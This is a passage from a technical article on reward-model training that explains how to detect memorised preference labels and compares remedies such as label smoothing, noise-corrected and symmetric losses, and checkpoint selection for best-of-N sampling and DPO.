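One can also use s and t to explain an accuracy of 50% on swapped training pairs. A judge that memorised the slot in half of the pairs and the text in the other half would score about 50%, as would a judge that guessed. For each pair, either s or t is large in the first judge, while both are small in the second.

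Accuracy falls to near zero only if the judge still recognises the pair after the swap. A judge that recognises the egg pair by its prompt will answer "A" again, which is now wrong. If it relied instead on the opening words of the first answer, it will treat the swapped pair as new, because those words no longer come first. Its accuracy would then fall to about 59%, the held-out level, which still shows that what it memorised depends on the training order.

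Swapping the two answers works best as a test when each pair kept the same order in every epoch. For a reward model, it only checks the evaluation code, since swapping the answers can't change their scores.

A judge that scores 99% in both orders could have memorised which text won, or it could simply be very good at judging these pairs. To tell which, the developer needs training labels that no good judge would reproduce.

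### Flipping labels on purpose

Before training, the developer flips 200 of 10,000 training labels at random and keeps a list of them. At every checkpoint, the developer counts how often the model picks the answer favoured by the flipped label. A model that has memorised nothing still agrees with about 30% of the flipped labels if its held-out accuracy is 70%, because it would have got those pairs wrong anyway. This baseline holds even if many of the original labels were wrong, because held-out accuracy also measures agreement with recorded labels.

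Suppose the model has memorised a share m of the flipped labels and treats the other flipped pairs as it would new ones. With held-out accuracy a:

agreement with flipped labels = m + (1 − m)(1 − a)

m = [agreement − (1 − a)] / a

The table adds invented agreement figures to the five-epoch run from the previous section.

| Epoch | Held-out accuracy | Agreement expected without memorisation | Measured agreement | Share of flips memorised |
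|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 33% | 34% | 1% |
| 2 | 70% | 30% | 41% | 16% |
| 3 | 69% | 31% | 66% | 51% |
| 4 | 61% | 39% | 90% | 84% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% | 97% | 95% |

With 200 flips, the standard error of the agreement is about three percentage points. The one-point excess after the first epoch is therefore within sampling error, but the 11-point excess after the second is probably real. By the third epoch, the model has memorised half of the false labels while held-out accuracy is still near its peak. If held-out accuracy had fallen while agreement stayed near the baseline, memorised labels would be an unlikely cause of the drop.

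With a pairwise judge, the developer can combine the two tests by running the judge on the flipped pairs in both orders. A judge that picks the false winner 97% of the time in both orders has memorised texts, while one whose rate drops from 97% to 3% after the swap has memorised slots.

Flipping one comparison in a ranking of nine answers usually contradicts the others, and a reward model may be unable to fit the flipped label. Reversing the whole ranking avoids this. If the file contains a swapped copy of a pair, both copies need the false label. The flips also add 2% noise to the training set, so a cautious developer would run the test on a model they don't intend to use.

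Random flips measure how readily a model memorises arbitrary labels, not how many of the existing errors it has learned. Existing errors may follow a pattern, which the model can learn as a rule. To test for this, a developer could flip every training label in one recognisable group, such as comparisons about cooking, and then test the model on held-out cooking comparisons whose labels are also reversed. A model that has learned the false rule will agree with those reversed labels without having trained on them. Random flips leave agreement on held-out comparisons at the baseline.

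### Rearranging pieces and groups

Suppose each cooking guide in a training set consists of four unrelated tips, which a script arranged in random order. None of the 24 possible orders is better than another. After training, the developer has the reward model score each guide in all 24 orders.

If the model hasn't memorised layouts, the training order should get the highest score in about one guide in 24, or ten (give or take three) of 240 guides that won their comparisons. A model that has memorised the layouts of particular guides will score winning guides highest in their training order much more often than that, and will tend to score losing guides lowest in theirs. A general preference for some layout would not separate winners from losers in this way, and it would also appear in held-out guides.

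The order usually does matter, as in a recipe, so the developer also has to shuffle held-out texts to measure how much accuracy falls because the texts themselves got worse. If accuracy drops from 91% to 80% on training comparisons and from 69% to 66% on held-out ones, the damage to the texts can account for about three points of the training drop. The remaining eight suggest that the model memorised something tied to layout. This estimate is rough because margins are usually wider on training comparisons, so the same damage reverses fewer verdicts there.

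To test whether a model has memorised the order of the comparisons, the developer has to train two models from the same starting weights, one with the same order in every epoch and one with a new order each time. Rearranging the training file after training can't test this, because the order isn't part of any input. If the fixed-order model has memorised the sequence, its loss on each batch just before the update will be lower than the other model's from the second epoch onward, though it need not be more accurate on held-out data. Yang and colleagues found this lower loss with news articles.

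One training run is enough to tell whether the model retains outcomes from earlier comparisons in the same ranking. The developer shuffles these comparisons throughout the training file and records the loss on each just before its update, along with how many times its answers have already appeared. If the model retains earlier outcomes, then at the same stage of training, the loss will be lower for comparisons whose answers have appeared more often. Otherwise, the number of earlier appearances will make no difference.

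### Measuring memorisation without a suspect

The memorisation score from the first section, which compares models trained on an example with models that were not, can be used without first suspecting a particular regularity. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied it to models that predict text. This is a different Zhang from the one who studied ad clicks. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the definition and adds that only a large difference counts as memorisation.

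The method takes a lot of compute because it needs many models. For each of three datasets, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small language models, each on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models trained on any given document. Easy documents usually had low scores. The hardest documents did too, because even the models trained on them couldn't predict them well. Texts with many near-copies also scored low, since leaving out one copy makes little difference.

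Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on each of two datasets, PRISM and Community. PRISM contains about 57,900 comparisons from 1,396 people in 38 countries, who rated answers from 21 chat models on a scale from 1 to 100. The English-language part of Community that they used has about 137,000 comparisons from about 770 people in India and the United States. Each person picked the best of four answers, all written by the same model.

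Each of the 25 training sets held out all the comparisons made by certain people, much as Ouyang and colleagues split their data by user. This stops a model from learning someone's taste from one choice and using it to predict another.

They trained each reward model for three epochs, using LoRA to adjust about 2% of the weights. Held-out accuracy peaked after the first epoch, then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community by the end of training. They continued past the peak on purpose, to study memorisation. The drop is direct evidence that training beyond one epoch can slightly reduce accuracy on human comparisons from the same source. The findings therefore describe overtrained models, and a model trained for one epoch may have memorised less, or different things.

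Training loss dropped sharply after each epoch, as in Howard and Whitaker's language model, and the drops continued in five runs that lasted ten epochs. Verhoeven and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had memorised their data.

### What the reward models memorised

To find out which kinds of comparisons had large memorisation scores, the researchers described each answer with 84 features, such as its length, tone and whether it refused the request, and added what the datasets recorded about the people and the chat models. They trained a small network to predict the scores from these features and calculated how much each group of features contributed to its predictions. The table shows the average size of those contributions, which are best compared within a column.

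| Features | PRISM | Community |
|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote each answer | 0.45 | One model wrote them all |
| Strength of preference | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Length and complexity | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Emotional tone | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| The person's background | 0.06 | 0.19 |

Comparisons with strong preferences tended to have high memorisation scores. On PRISM, models trained on a comparison gave the recorded winner a steadily higher probability as the preference grew stronger, while models not trained on it hardly did. Verhoeven and colleagues call this memorisation misallocated, because a model lowers its loss by widening margins on easy comparisons without learning much that helps on new ones.

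Two details of the experiment may explain part of the result. On PRISM, the loss included a term for the strength of each preference, which earlier work had found to help on clear comparisons and hurt on close ones. On Community, the researchers estimated strength from prompts that several people had answered. If six people in ten prefer one of two answers and four prefer the other, a reward model can't fit all ten labels, so it can't fully memorise the comparison. A model trained with a plain loss and no repeated prompts would be a fairer test, though neither detail shows that the researchers are wrong.

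The identity of the chat model mattered most on PRISM. The reward models never received its name, but a chat model's style can reveal it. Their average scores for the 21 chat models closely followed people's ratings, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.85. On comparisons that a usually popular chat model lost, the reward models did much worse if they hadn't trained on the comparison, and only moderately worse if they had. They had evidently learned which chat models usually win and memorised many of the exceptions. The general rule is only partly an artifact, since better chat models write better answers, but it will fail when the set of chat models changes.

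On Community, memorisation was high for people with at most a secondary education, who made up about 14% of the users. They didn't differ noticeably from other users in their English or topics, but almost all of them came from a second recruitment wave. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to recruitment. However, the second wave consisted almost entirely of people with this level of education, so the data can't separate the effect of recruitment from that of education well.

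By contrast, length and complexity contributed 0.36 to predictions of how well the models did on held-out PRISM comparisons, but only 0.15 for comparisons they had trained on. On new pairs, the models applied a general preference for longer, more complex answers, but they memorised the training pairs where the shorter answer had won. Similarly, they generalised easily when people preferred an answer that complied with a request, but had to memorise cases where people preferred a refusal.

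A separate analysis used differences between the language model's internal representations of the two answers and gave a similar result for PRISM. In the comparisons with the largest scores, the winning answer was often very short, sometimes a single word. Comparisons with middling results both with and without training were often about political controversies. On Community, the categories were much harder to tell apart.

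### How far to trust a single score

A score based on five held-out runs can be noisy. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability a model gives to the recorded winner varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error is then about 0.09 for the average over five runs and 0.045 for the average over 20. The score combines both averages, so its standard error is about 0.10, and a score of 0.15 could easily be due to chance. Averages over thousands of comparisons are more reliable, so the findings about groups are stronger than any claim about one comparison.

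Holding out people also means that a comparison's score reflects the effect of training on all the choices made by the same person, about 41 per person in PRISM and about 178 in Community. Verhoeven and colleagues found that scores varied much more within people than between them. This makes it less likely that the scores mainly measured personal taste, though taste may still have had some effect.

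The researchers also didn't retrain the model after shortening an answer or changing its style, so a feature may seem to matter only because it tends to occur with something else.

A high score doesn't show that a label is wrong, either. A flipped label and a correct exception, such as the one-word answer in the first section, could both score 0.75. A developer can use the score to choose which comparisons to check, but someone still has to read them.

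### Watching a single training run

*Dataset cartography* is a cheaper way to examine individual examples. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, trained a text classifier once and recorded the probability it gave to each example's label after every epoch. If p_e is that probability after epoch e, and there are E epochs, each example gets two coordinates:

confidence = (1/E) × Σ p_e

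variability = √[(1/E) × Σ (p_e − confidence)²]

The resulting map has three regions. Examples with high confidence and low variability are easy to learn, those with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn, and those with high variability are ambiguous. Many of the hard examples had wrong labels. On one dataset, the coordinates were fairly stable across random seeds, with an average correlation of at least 0.75 between runs.

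The map can't separate memorisation from ordinary learning because it only uses models that have trained on the example. Suppose two comparisons both have probabilities of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95 over three epochs. The map puts them at the same point, with a confidence of 0.75 and a variability of 0.19. For one of them, a model trained on the rest of the data might also reach 0.95, so its memorisation score would be zero. For the other, such a model might give only 0.20, which would mean a memorisation score of 0.75.

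Wrong labels can also become harder to identify when the model memorises them. A wrong label whose probability stays near 0.20 throughout training is clearly hard to learn. If its probability rises from 0.20 to 0.60 and then 0.95, its variability is 0.31, and it moves to the ambiguous region, which also contains many correct labels. A developer looking for errors should therefore look at the early epochs, before the model has fitted them.

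*A Long Way to Go* applied the method to reward models, averaging the margin instead of the probability over epochs two to five. Most training comparisons had an average margin near zero. The longer answer had won in most of those with large positive margins and lost in most of those with large negative margins. The models were still confidently wrong about the comparisons with large negative margins after repeated training, so they had not memorised those labels.

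This differs from the pattern Verhoeven and colleagues describe, where reward models memorised exceptions to the length rule, but the models and data also differed. Using the map to choose which comparisons to keep also worked poorly. When the researchers retrained on about half of the data, chosen for low confidence, evaluation accuracy fell from 70% to 59.5% on StackExchange and by about three points on each of the other two datasets.

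*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent method with a similar name. It scores the answers to each prompt with an outside judge, an existing reward model or a comparison with a reference answer, then plots the average of those scores against their variance. The map doesn't follow a model through training, so it contains no information about memorisation.

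Comparing the recorded ratings with outside scores may still help find wrong labels. Lee and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between the two and treat a low value as a warning. In one UltraFeedback example, the answer was supposed to give a singer's name and nothing else. The only answer that did so was rated 2.75, below two that added irrelevant text, although its outside score was far higher.

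Cosine similarity is an odd choice here, because it also depends on how uneven the scores are. Suppose two answers have ratings of 4 and 3. Outside scores of 0.9 and 0.1 rank the answers in the same order and give a similarity of 0.86, but scores of 0.5 and 0.6 reverse the order and give a higher similarity of 0.97. Checking whether the two sources rank the answers in the same order would avoid this problem.

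The test of the flagged labels was also inconclusive. The researchers took the 1% of UltraFeedback with the lowest similarity and trained policies on either the original labels or preferences derived from the outside scores. The new preferences raised the win rate on MT-Bench from 25.6% to 28.8% with DPO, but lowered it from 30.9% to 28.1% with SimPO, a related method.

A developer can roughly measure memorisation from one ordinary run. The model's prediction just before its first update on a comparison is in effect a held-out one, so the score is the probability after the third epoch minus the probability before that first update. For comparisons early in the first epoch, this difference also includes most of what the model later learned in general, so the last tenth of that epoch is the best part to use, provided that the file was shuffled and no answers repeat.

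Two runs give a cleaner test. The developer splits the data in half by prompt or by person and trains one model on each half, so each comparison is in the training data of exactly one model. The scores for single comparisons will be too noisy to use, and each model has only half the data. But if the average score is 0.30 among 1,000 comparisons from one recruitment wave and 0.10 among the rest, that wave is worth examining before paying for 25 runs.

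## How can the fall be prevented, and which checkpoint should be kept?

The most dependable way to prevent a fall in held-out accuracy is to repeat comparisons less and keep a checkpoint from before the fall. Changing the labels or the loss may also help, but most tests of these remedies report only final results, which don't show whether a remedy delayed the fall or raised accuracy from the start. The checkpoint with the highest held-out accuracy is a sensible default, though it won't always train the best policy.

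Redrawing the order of the answers and batching each prompt's comparisons together deal with particular artifacts. The other remedies are more general.

### Stopping early and repeating less

In early stopping, a developer tests the model on held-out comparisons throughout training and keeps the checkpoint that does best. This takes time, and the model can't train on the held-out comparisons. Wang and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on HH, found that an ordinary reward model's performance on the original validation set peaked at around 4,500 updates and then declined. Keeping the checkpoint from the peak would have avoided that decline.

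Early stopping limits memorisation but does not prevent it. In the invented run with deliberately flipped labels, the model had already memorised 16% of those labels when held-out accuracy peaked.

Cohere avoided a second epoch on the same data by dividing its training into two stages. The first was a single epoch on about four million "lower quality" comparisons, which an ensemble of reward models had relabelled. The second used about 350,000 better comparisons, with a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 4 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16 instead of 1,024. If those batch sizes count comparisons, the first stage took about 3,900 updates and each pass over the second set took about 21,900, so most of the updates came from the better data, though each was much smaller. Cohere doesn't give the number of epochs in the second stage, but its reason for having two stages suggests there was only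 one.

The finished model scored 92.7% on RewardBench, but Cohere reports no comparison with a single mixed epoch, so we can't tell how much the two stages helped. The method also needs millions of comparisons, and labels from an ensemble can contain errors that its members share.

With less data, stopping after one epoch can end training too early. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models under controlled conditions for *RewardBench 2* and found that, contrary to accepted practice, training for more than one epoch can help. A developer who can run frequent tests has good reason to continue into a second epoch and check whether held-out accuracy improves.

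### Softer labels

Label smoothing stops the loss from rewarding ever wider margins by treating each recorded choice as slightly uncertain. With m as the margin for the recorded winner and α as the amount of smoothing:

loss = −(1 − α) log σ(m) − α log σ(−m)

This loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − α)/α), or about 2.2 when α is 0.1. If the margin grows past that point, each update narrows it again. Cohere's second stage similarly labeled its most reliable comparisons 0.999, which puts the best margin at 6.9, and labeled ties 0.5, which puts it at zero.

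Smoothing makes a memorised error less confident but doesn't correct it. If the breakfast answer is wrongly recorded as the winner, the smoothed loss on that pair is lowest when the breakfast answer scores 2.2 higher than the six-minute answer.

The evidence for label smoothing is mixed. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on only the 10% of HH with the strongest preferences. Its training loss quickly approached zero while its validation loss rose. Soft labels slowed the fall in training loss and significantly improved performance.

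Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, found no such benefit (a different Yang from the one who studied news articles). Smoothing changed held-out accuracy from 72.1% to 71.5% with 400,000 training comparisons, and from 68.8% to 68.5% with 40,000. These differences are about one standard error or less on a test of 8,000 comparisons. Smoothing may help more with easy comparisons, where overconfidence is the main problem, than with a whole dataset.

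Wang and colleagues also used their ten reward models to correct labels, flipping or smoothing a label when the models' average margin was below zero. These corrections made accuracy more stable on comparisons that GPT-4 had relabelled. The main drawback is having to train ten extra models. The method may also "correct" the labels of people whose preferences are unusual but sincere.

A third change, the adaptive margin, requires a wider margin for pairs with a stronger preference, as measured by the ten models. It subtracts the preference strength from the margin before applying σ. (The paper's formula subtracts it afterwards, which is probably a misprint because it would then have no effect on training.) Wang and colleagues recommend this change for almost all preference data, but a model trained with it alone also peaked at around 4,500 updates and then declined.

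### Labels that move toward the model's predictions

Iterative data smoothing, the method Zhu and colleagues developed, changes the labels during training. Each recorded label y starts at 1, meaning that the recorded winner is certainly better. Every epoch has two steps, where θ stands for the model's weights:

loss = −y log σ(m) − (1 − y) log σ(−m)

1. θ ← θ − α × (slope of the loss)

2. y ← (1 − β) × y + β × σ(m)

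In their experiments with language models, the learning rate α is 0.00001, and β, which sets how fast the labels move, is 0.7. Suppose the model gives a recorded winner a 60% chance after the first epoch. The new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.72. If the model gives it only a 20% chance, the new label is 0.44, which favours the other answer. With this β, one epoch reverses any label where the model gives the recorded winner less than about a 29% chance.

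This method can correct a labelling error before the model memorises it, but it can also reverse a correct label on an example that breaks the usual pattern. If the model has learned that longer answers usually win, it may give a one-word answer that people rightly preferred only a 20% chance of winning. The method cannot distinguish this case from a labelling error.

Zhu and colleagues analyse a simplified version in which labels and scores change continuously. For a pair compared only once, their equations imply that the margin stops growing when:

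m = (s/β) × (1 − σ(m))

If training changes a pair's scores ten times as fast as the label changes, the recorded winner ends with a probability of 84%. If the scores change a tenth as fast as the label, it ends with 51%. With fixed labels, the probability would keep rising toward 100%. Updating the labels therefore limits confidence most for pairs whose scores are least affected by the data.

When each answer in a pair wins some of the comparisons, the labels and scores keep changing until the two answers have equal scores, so training must stop before then. Zhu and colleagues prove that the model's probability can come close to the observed win rate before this point if the labels have barely changed. Their language model experiments don't meet this condition, because with β at 0.7, only 2.7% of the original label remains after three epochs.

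The gains are published only as curves, without numerical values. In a simulation with 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 options, run with only one random seed, test loss kept falling with the new method but eventually rose with the ordinary loss. Reward models trained on HH showed the same difference, though part of it may come from returning to the best checkpoint after each epoch. Larger models gained more after the first epoch.

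A second version of the method keeps the labels fixed and gives less weight to comparisons where the model's predictions are uncertain. In theory it has an advantage, because with unlimited data training can settle at the true scores. But in preliminary experiments it performed worse than the first version and still overfitted. Both versions require the developer to score the whole training set after every epoch.

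### Correcting the loss for a known error rate

If a developer knows that a share e of the labels are random flips, they can adjust the loss so that the flips cancel on average. Let L(right) be the ordinary loss on a pair's true label and L(wrong) the loss on the opposite label. The aim is to find corrected losses, C(right) and C(wrong), whose average over possible flips equals the loss on the true label:

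(1 − e) C(right) + e C(wrong) = L(right)

e C(right) + (1 − e) C(wrong) = L(wrong)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − e and the second by e, then subtracting, removes C(wrong). The factor left in front of C(right) is (1 − e)² − e², which equals 1 − 2e. Swapping the labels gives the same expression for C(wrong), so one formula works for every recorded label:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) L(original) − e L(flipped)] / (1 − 2e)

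L(original) is the loss on the recorded label, and L(flipped) is the loss on the reversed label. Substituting the formula into the first equation cancels the L(wrong) terms and leaves L(right), so the formula is unbiased.

Suppose e is 20% and the better answer has a margin of 1. The ordinary loss is 0.31 on the true label and 1.31 on the wrong one. The corrected losses are −0.02 and 1.65, and their average, weighted 80% to 20%, is 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss on the true label.

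However, flipping a single label now changes the loss more. The ordinary losses on the two labels differ by the margin, so the corrected losses differ by the margin divided by 1 − 2e. The table shows the effect at a margin of 1.

| Flip rate e | 1 / (1 − 2e) | Standard deviation of the corrected loss | Comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 | 0.38 | 1,400 |
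| 20% | 1.67 | 0.67 | 4,400 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.15 | 13,000 |
| 40% | 5 | 2.4 | 60,000 |
| 45% | 10 | 5.0 | 250,000 |
| 49% | 50 | 25 | 6.2 million |

At 50%, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

The correction can also encourage memorisation. It is unbiased only for a model whose scores don't depend on which labels were flipped, and the scores of a model that has memorised the training set do depend on that. Such a model can lower the corrected loss without limit by widening every recorded margin. With e at 20%, a comparison with a margin of 5 still pushes the model toward the recorded winner with a strength of 0.34, about 50 times as much as under the ordinary loss. Early stopping is therefore even more important with the correction than in ordinary training.

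The developer must also estimate e. If the estimate is too low, some of the noise remains, and the effect resembles mild label smoothing. If it is too high, even the average loss on pairs with a clear winner has no minimum, and training keeps widening their margins. Training still favors the better answer in both cases, as long as both the true and the estimated flip rates are below 50%.

In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) credit this use of the correction to robust DPO (rDPO), a 2024 method. They flipped 20% to 40% of the labels in HH and UltraFeedback and gave rDPO the true flip rate, but its win rates were within half a point of ordinary DPO's. Random flips mostly reduce a model's confidence without changing which answer it prefers, so restoring that confidence may not improve the output much.

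*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found a larger effect in tests with two language models and three datasets. With 40% of labels flipped, rDPO did better than DPO in all six cases, by 0.5 to 10.8 points. It did better in three cases with 20% flipped, and in none when no labels were flipped. The correction may therefore be worth trying when label errors are very common, although it is also least stable then.

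### Losses that reduce the push from contradicted labels

Another approach is to choose a loss under which flips don't change which model does best on average. Nishimori and colleagues use symmetric losses, for which the losses on a label and its reverse always add up to a constant K:

ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) = K

If a share e of the labels are flipped, the average loss becomes:

(1 − e) ℓ(m) + e ℓ(−m) = (1 − 2e) ℓ(m) + eK

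For any flip rate e below 50%, the margins that minimise this expression also minimise the loss on clean labels, so the developer doesn't need to know e. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(m)), is one example of a symmetric loss.

ROPO's loss is a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the sigmoid loss, where α controls how much the sigmoid loss counts. Liang and colleagues set α to 14 in most of their experiments. The table compares how strongly each loss pushes a reward model toward the recorded winner. The figures are best compared within a column, because the learning rate also affects the size of an update.

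| Margin for the recorded winner | Ordinary loss | Smoothed, α = 0.1 | Noise-corrected, e = 20% | ROPO, α = 14 | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.33 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.21 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The first three losses produce the largest updates when the model strongly favors the response that the label rejects, so wrong labels come to dominate late training. ROPO and the sigmoid loss produce the largest updates when the model rates the two responses about equally. Once the model has learned the general preference, any label that contradicts it therefore has little effect, whether the label is flipped or correct, so the model may fail to learn rare exceptions.

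The sigmoid loss also discards information about how strong a preference is. If 60% of people prefer one answer, the ordinary loss is lowest at a margin of 0.4. The sigmoid loss keeps falling as the margin grows, just as it would if everyone preferred that answer. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a reward model with the correct ranking is enough to improve a policy over its starting point. This guarantee is weak because the improved policy can still be much worse than one trained on accurate scores.

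They tested five losses on pairs of handwritten digits, where the reward model had to pick the larger digit. Each network trained for 100 epochs on 10,000 pairs. The table shows test accuracy for three of the losses. (The ramp loss is another symmetric loss.)

| Labels flipped | Ordinary loss | Sigmoid loss | Ramp loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8% | 91.2% | 92.2% |
| 20% | 73.9% | 85.6% | 86.8% |
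| 40% | 58.3% | 68.8% | 70.8% |

With enough data, random label flips shouldn't change which digit a network learns to predict under the ordinary loss. A 16-point drop with 20% of labels flipped therefore suggests that the networks memorised wrong labels over the 100 epochs. Without accuracies from earlier epochs, we can't tell whether the symmetric losses prevented a fall or produced a higher peak.

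Nishimori and colleagues trained language models on 20,000 comparisons for one epoch. On UltraFeedback, the sigmoid loss had a win rate of 63.3% with no added label flips, compared with 60.3% for DPO. With 40% of labels flipped, the win rates were 60.7% and 55.5%. They used each comparison only once, so the result can't show whether the loss would prevent memorisation in later epochs.

Their theory assumes that errors don't depend on the texts, but it allows for errors that depend on position. Suppose the better answer comes first in 80% of pairs, and annotators label all of those correctly but mislabel half of the others. A reward model can't use position, so the effect on it is the same as flipping 10% of all labels at random. A pairwise judge, however, could learn the bias toward the first slot.

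### Discarding suspicious comparisons

After a round of training, the full ROPO method also discards the comparisons with the highest loss, usually 20% of the data. The policy then generates new answers to the prompts from those comparisons, and the method pairs these with the original answers, treating the new ones as worse.

In one experiment, about 60% of the discarded comparisons had deliberately flipped labels, compared with about 34% when Liang and colleagues ranked comparisons by DPO's loss. The other 40% had their original labels. Some of those labels were probably wrong, but the method also discards correctly labeled comparisons that are difficult for the model.

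In Liang and colleagues' ablation of ROPO, the loss improved the win rate more than filtering did when 40% of labels were flipped, although they call filtering the most effective part of their method. DPO had a win rate of 82.7%. ROPO's loss alone raised this to 86.3%, adding filtering raised it to 88.1%, and then adding new answers lowered it slightly to 87.7%. With no added flips, the loss alone did worse than DPO.

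### Preserving what the language model already knows

Yang and colleagues try to limit overfitting by keeping the reward model good at writing text. A new reward model starts with a randomly initialised final layer, and early training of that layer can distort useful features in the rest of the network. Their method, the generalisable reward model (GRM), keeps the original output layer for text alongside the new one for scores. Both layers read the same hidden states, which are the network's internal representations of the text. The total loss is:

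(1 − α) × (ordinary preference loss) + α × (text-generation loss)

The simplest text-generation loss rewards the model for giving a high probability to the chosen answer, where β sets the scale:

−log σ(β log π(chosen answer | prompt))

To lower both losses, the model has to keep its hidden states useful for predicting text. This should make it harder for the model to reorganise them around accidental patterns in the preference data. The table gives accuracies for a two-billion-parameter model, where GRM is the version trained with the text-generation loss above. HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench contain comparisons from sources other than the training data.

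| Training set and method | Held-out comparisons, same source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000, ordinary loss | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000, three-model ensemble | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| 400,000, GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 40,000, ordinary loss | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000, three-model ensemble | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| 40,000, GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

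GRM helped more with the smaller dataset, where overfitting is more likely, but its largest gains were on comparisons from other sources. Training only a new output module and leaving the rest of the network unchanged gave just 64% accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same source. The model therefore has to change its features to learn preferences, and GRM limits that change without preventing it.

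The method requires no extra data and only one model. Over several epochs, though, training the model to write the winning answers could strengthen the traces of training labels described earlier. These final accuracies can't show whether it does.

### Is the most accurate checkpoint the best reward model?

Held-out accuracy is the best measure if a developer will use the model to choose between pairs like those in the test set. But developers often use reward models for best-of-N sampling, in which a policy writes N answers and the reward model picks one. A few extreme scores can then make the chosen answers much worse. Suppose a checkpoint ranks answers perfectly, except that 5% of answers are terrible and get enormous scores. It picks the better of two random answers about 90% of the time. But among 16 answers, there is a 56% chance that at least one is terrible, and the checkpoint will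 then pick a terrible one. Another checkpoint could have the same accuracy but make all its mistakes between answers of nearly equal quality, which would barely lower the quality of the answers it picks.

Malik and colleagues evaluated more than 100 reward models on RewardBench 2, which contains 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. They report a strong correlation between benchmark scores and results in best-of-N sampling. They also describe the benchmark as a helpful signal for training a policy with reinforcement learning, but policies could do much worse if the reward model came from a different family of language models than the policy, even if the reward model scored well.

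Checkpoints from one run all come from the same language model, so this exception doesn't apply when choosing between them. But a correlation across many reward models is weaker evidence about two checkpoints from one run. The 21 leading models in their table score between 72.5% and 84.1%, whereas neighbouring checkpoints may differ by only a point or two. Other differences, such as their confidence when they are wrong, could matter more than accuracy.

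The benchmark's "Ties" test could help with this. Its questions have several correct answers, such as the colours of the rainbow. The score depends partly on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the differences among the correct ones. The model with the highest overall score got 81.2% on this test, while the runner-up got 90.1%. A developer could use similar questions to find checkpoints that have become too confident about small differences.

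Two experiments suggest that choosing a checkpoint by its validation results can lead to a worse policy. Zhu and colleagues trained reward models with ordinary training and with iterative data smoothing, kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each, and trained policies against both on HH. Despite this early stopping, the policy trained against the ordinary model began to over-optimise within a few thousand steps, while the other kept improving.

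Similarly, Wang and colleagues' uncorrected reward model did better on the original validation labels, but GPT-4 preferred the policies trained with the team's changes, especially on harmful prompts. However, both experiments compared training methods, so they don't show that an earlier or later checkpoint from the same run would have trained a better policy.

A developer can use held-out accuracy to narrow the choice to a few checkpoints, then compare how they perform in use. Best-of-N sampling is a practical first test that takes little compute, because every checkpoint can score the same set of answers. If the reward model will be used to train a policy, a short training run against each remaining candidate is a more direct test. People or an independent judge should compare the resulting answers, since each reward model would give higher scores to the policy trained against it.

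### Choosing a checkpoint in DPO

The DPO loss implies a score for each answer:

score = β log [π(answer) / π_ref(answer)]

Here π is the probability under the policy, and π_ref is the probability under the fixed reference model, usually the policy before preference training. Ranking accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer has the higher score. Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's own answer to a reference answer.

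Training can improve the ranking of two answers while making the better one less likely. Suppose it makes the chosen answer ten times less likely and the rejected answer a thousand times less likely. With β at 0.1, their scores are −0.23 and −0.69, so the ranking is correct. The lost probability has gone to other answers, whose quality the comparison doesn't measure.

In Liang and colleagues' experiments on summaries, the effect of further DPO epochs depended on how many labels were flipped. With no added flips, a second epoch raised Llama 2's win rate from 49.0% to 53.6%. With 20% of labels flipped, Llama 2's win rate fell from 42.4% after one epoch to 39.2% after three, and Mistral's fell from 56.8% to 48.6%. Over the same period, the full ROPO method raised both models' win rates to about 78%. ROPO also trained on newly written answers, so avoiding memorisation may not explain all of the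 improvement.

The falls are consistent with memorised errors, but the comparison by epoch gives only win rates, so it can't show whether ranking accuracy had already fallen when Llama 2's output improved in the second epoch. NVIDIA's DPO runs also worked best with two epochs. InstructGPT's 16-epoch run is still the clearest evidence that an overfitted model can write better answers, though it came before any preference training.

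A developer choosing between DPO checkpoints therefore has to compare the answers the checkpoints generate. On 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. To confirm a rise as small as Llama 2's 4.6 points, the developer would probably need more prompts or a paired analysis.
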